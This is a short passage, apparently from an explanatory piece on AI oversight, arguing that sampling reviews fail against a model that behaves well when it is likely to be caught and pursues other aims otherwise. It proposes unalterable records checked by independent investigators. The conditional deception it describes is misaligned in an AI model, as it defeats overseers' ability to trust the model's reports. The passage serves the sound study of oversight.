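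Sampling works worst against a model that hides what it does. Research that Rao and colleagues cite raises the possibility that a model could behave well when it is likely to be caught and pursue other aims when it isn't. Reviewers might then catch 80% of planted cases and none of the real ones. Investigators would need records that the model can't alter, such as a bank's own list of payments or a hospital's blood tests, and someone independent of the developer who is free to compare them with the model's reports.
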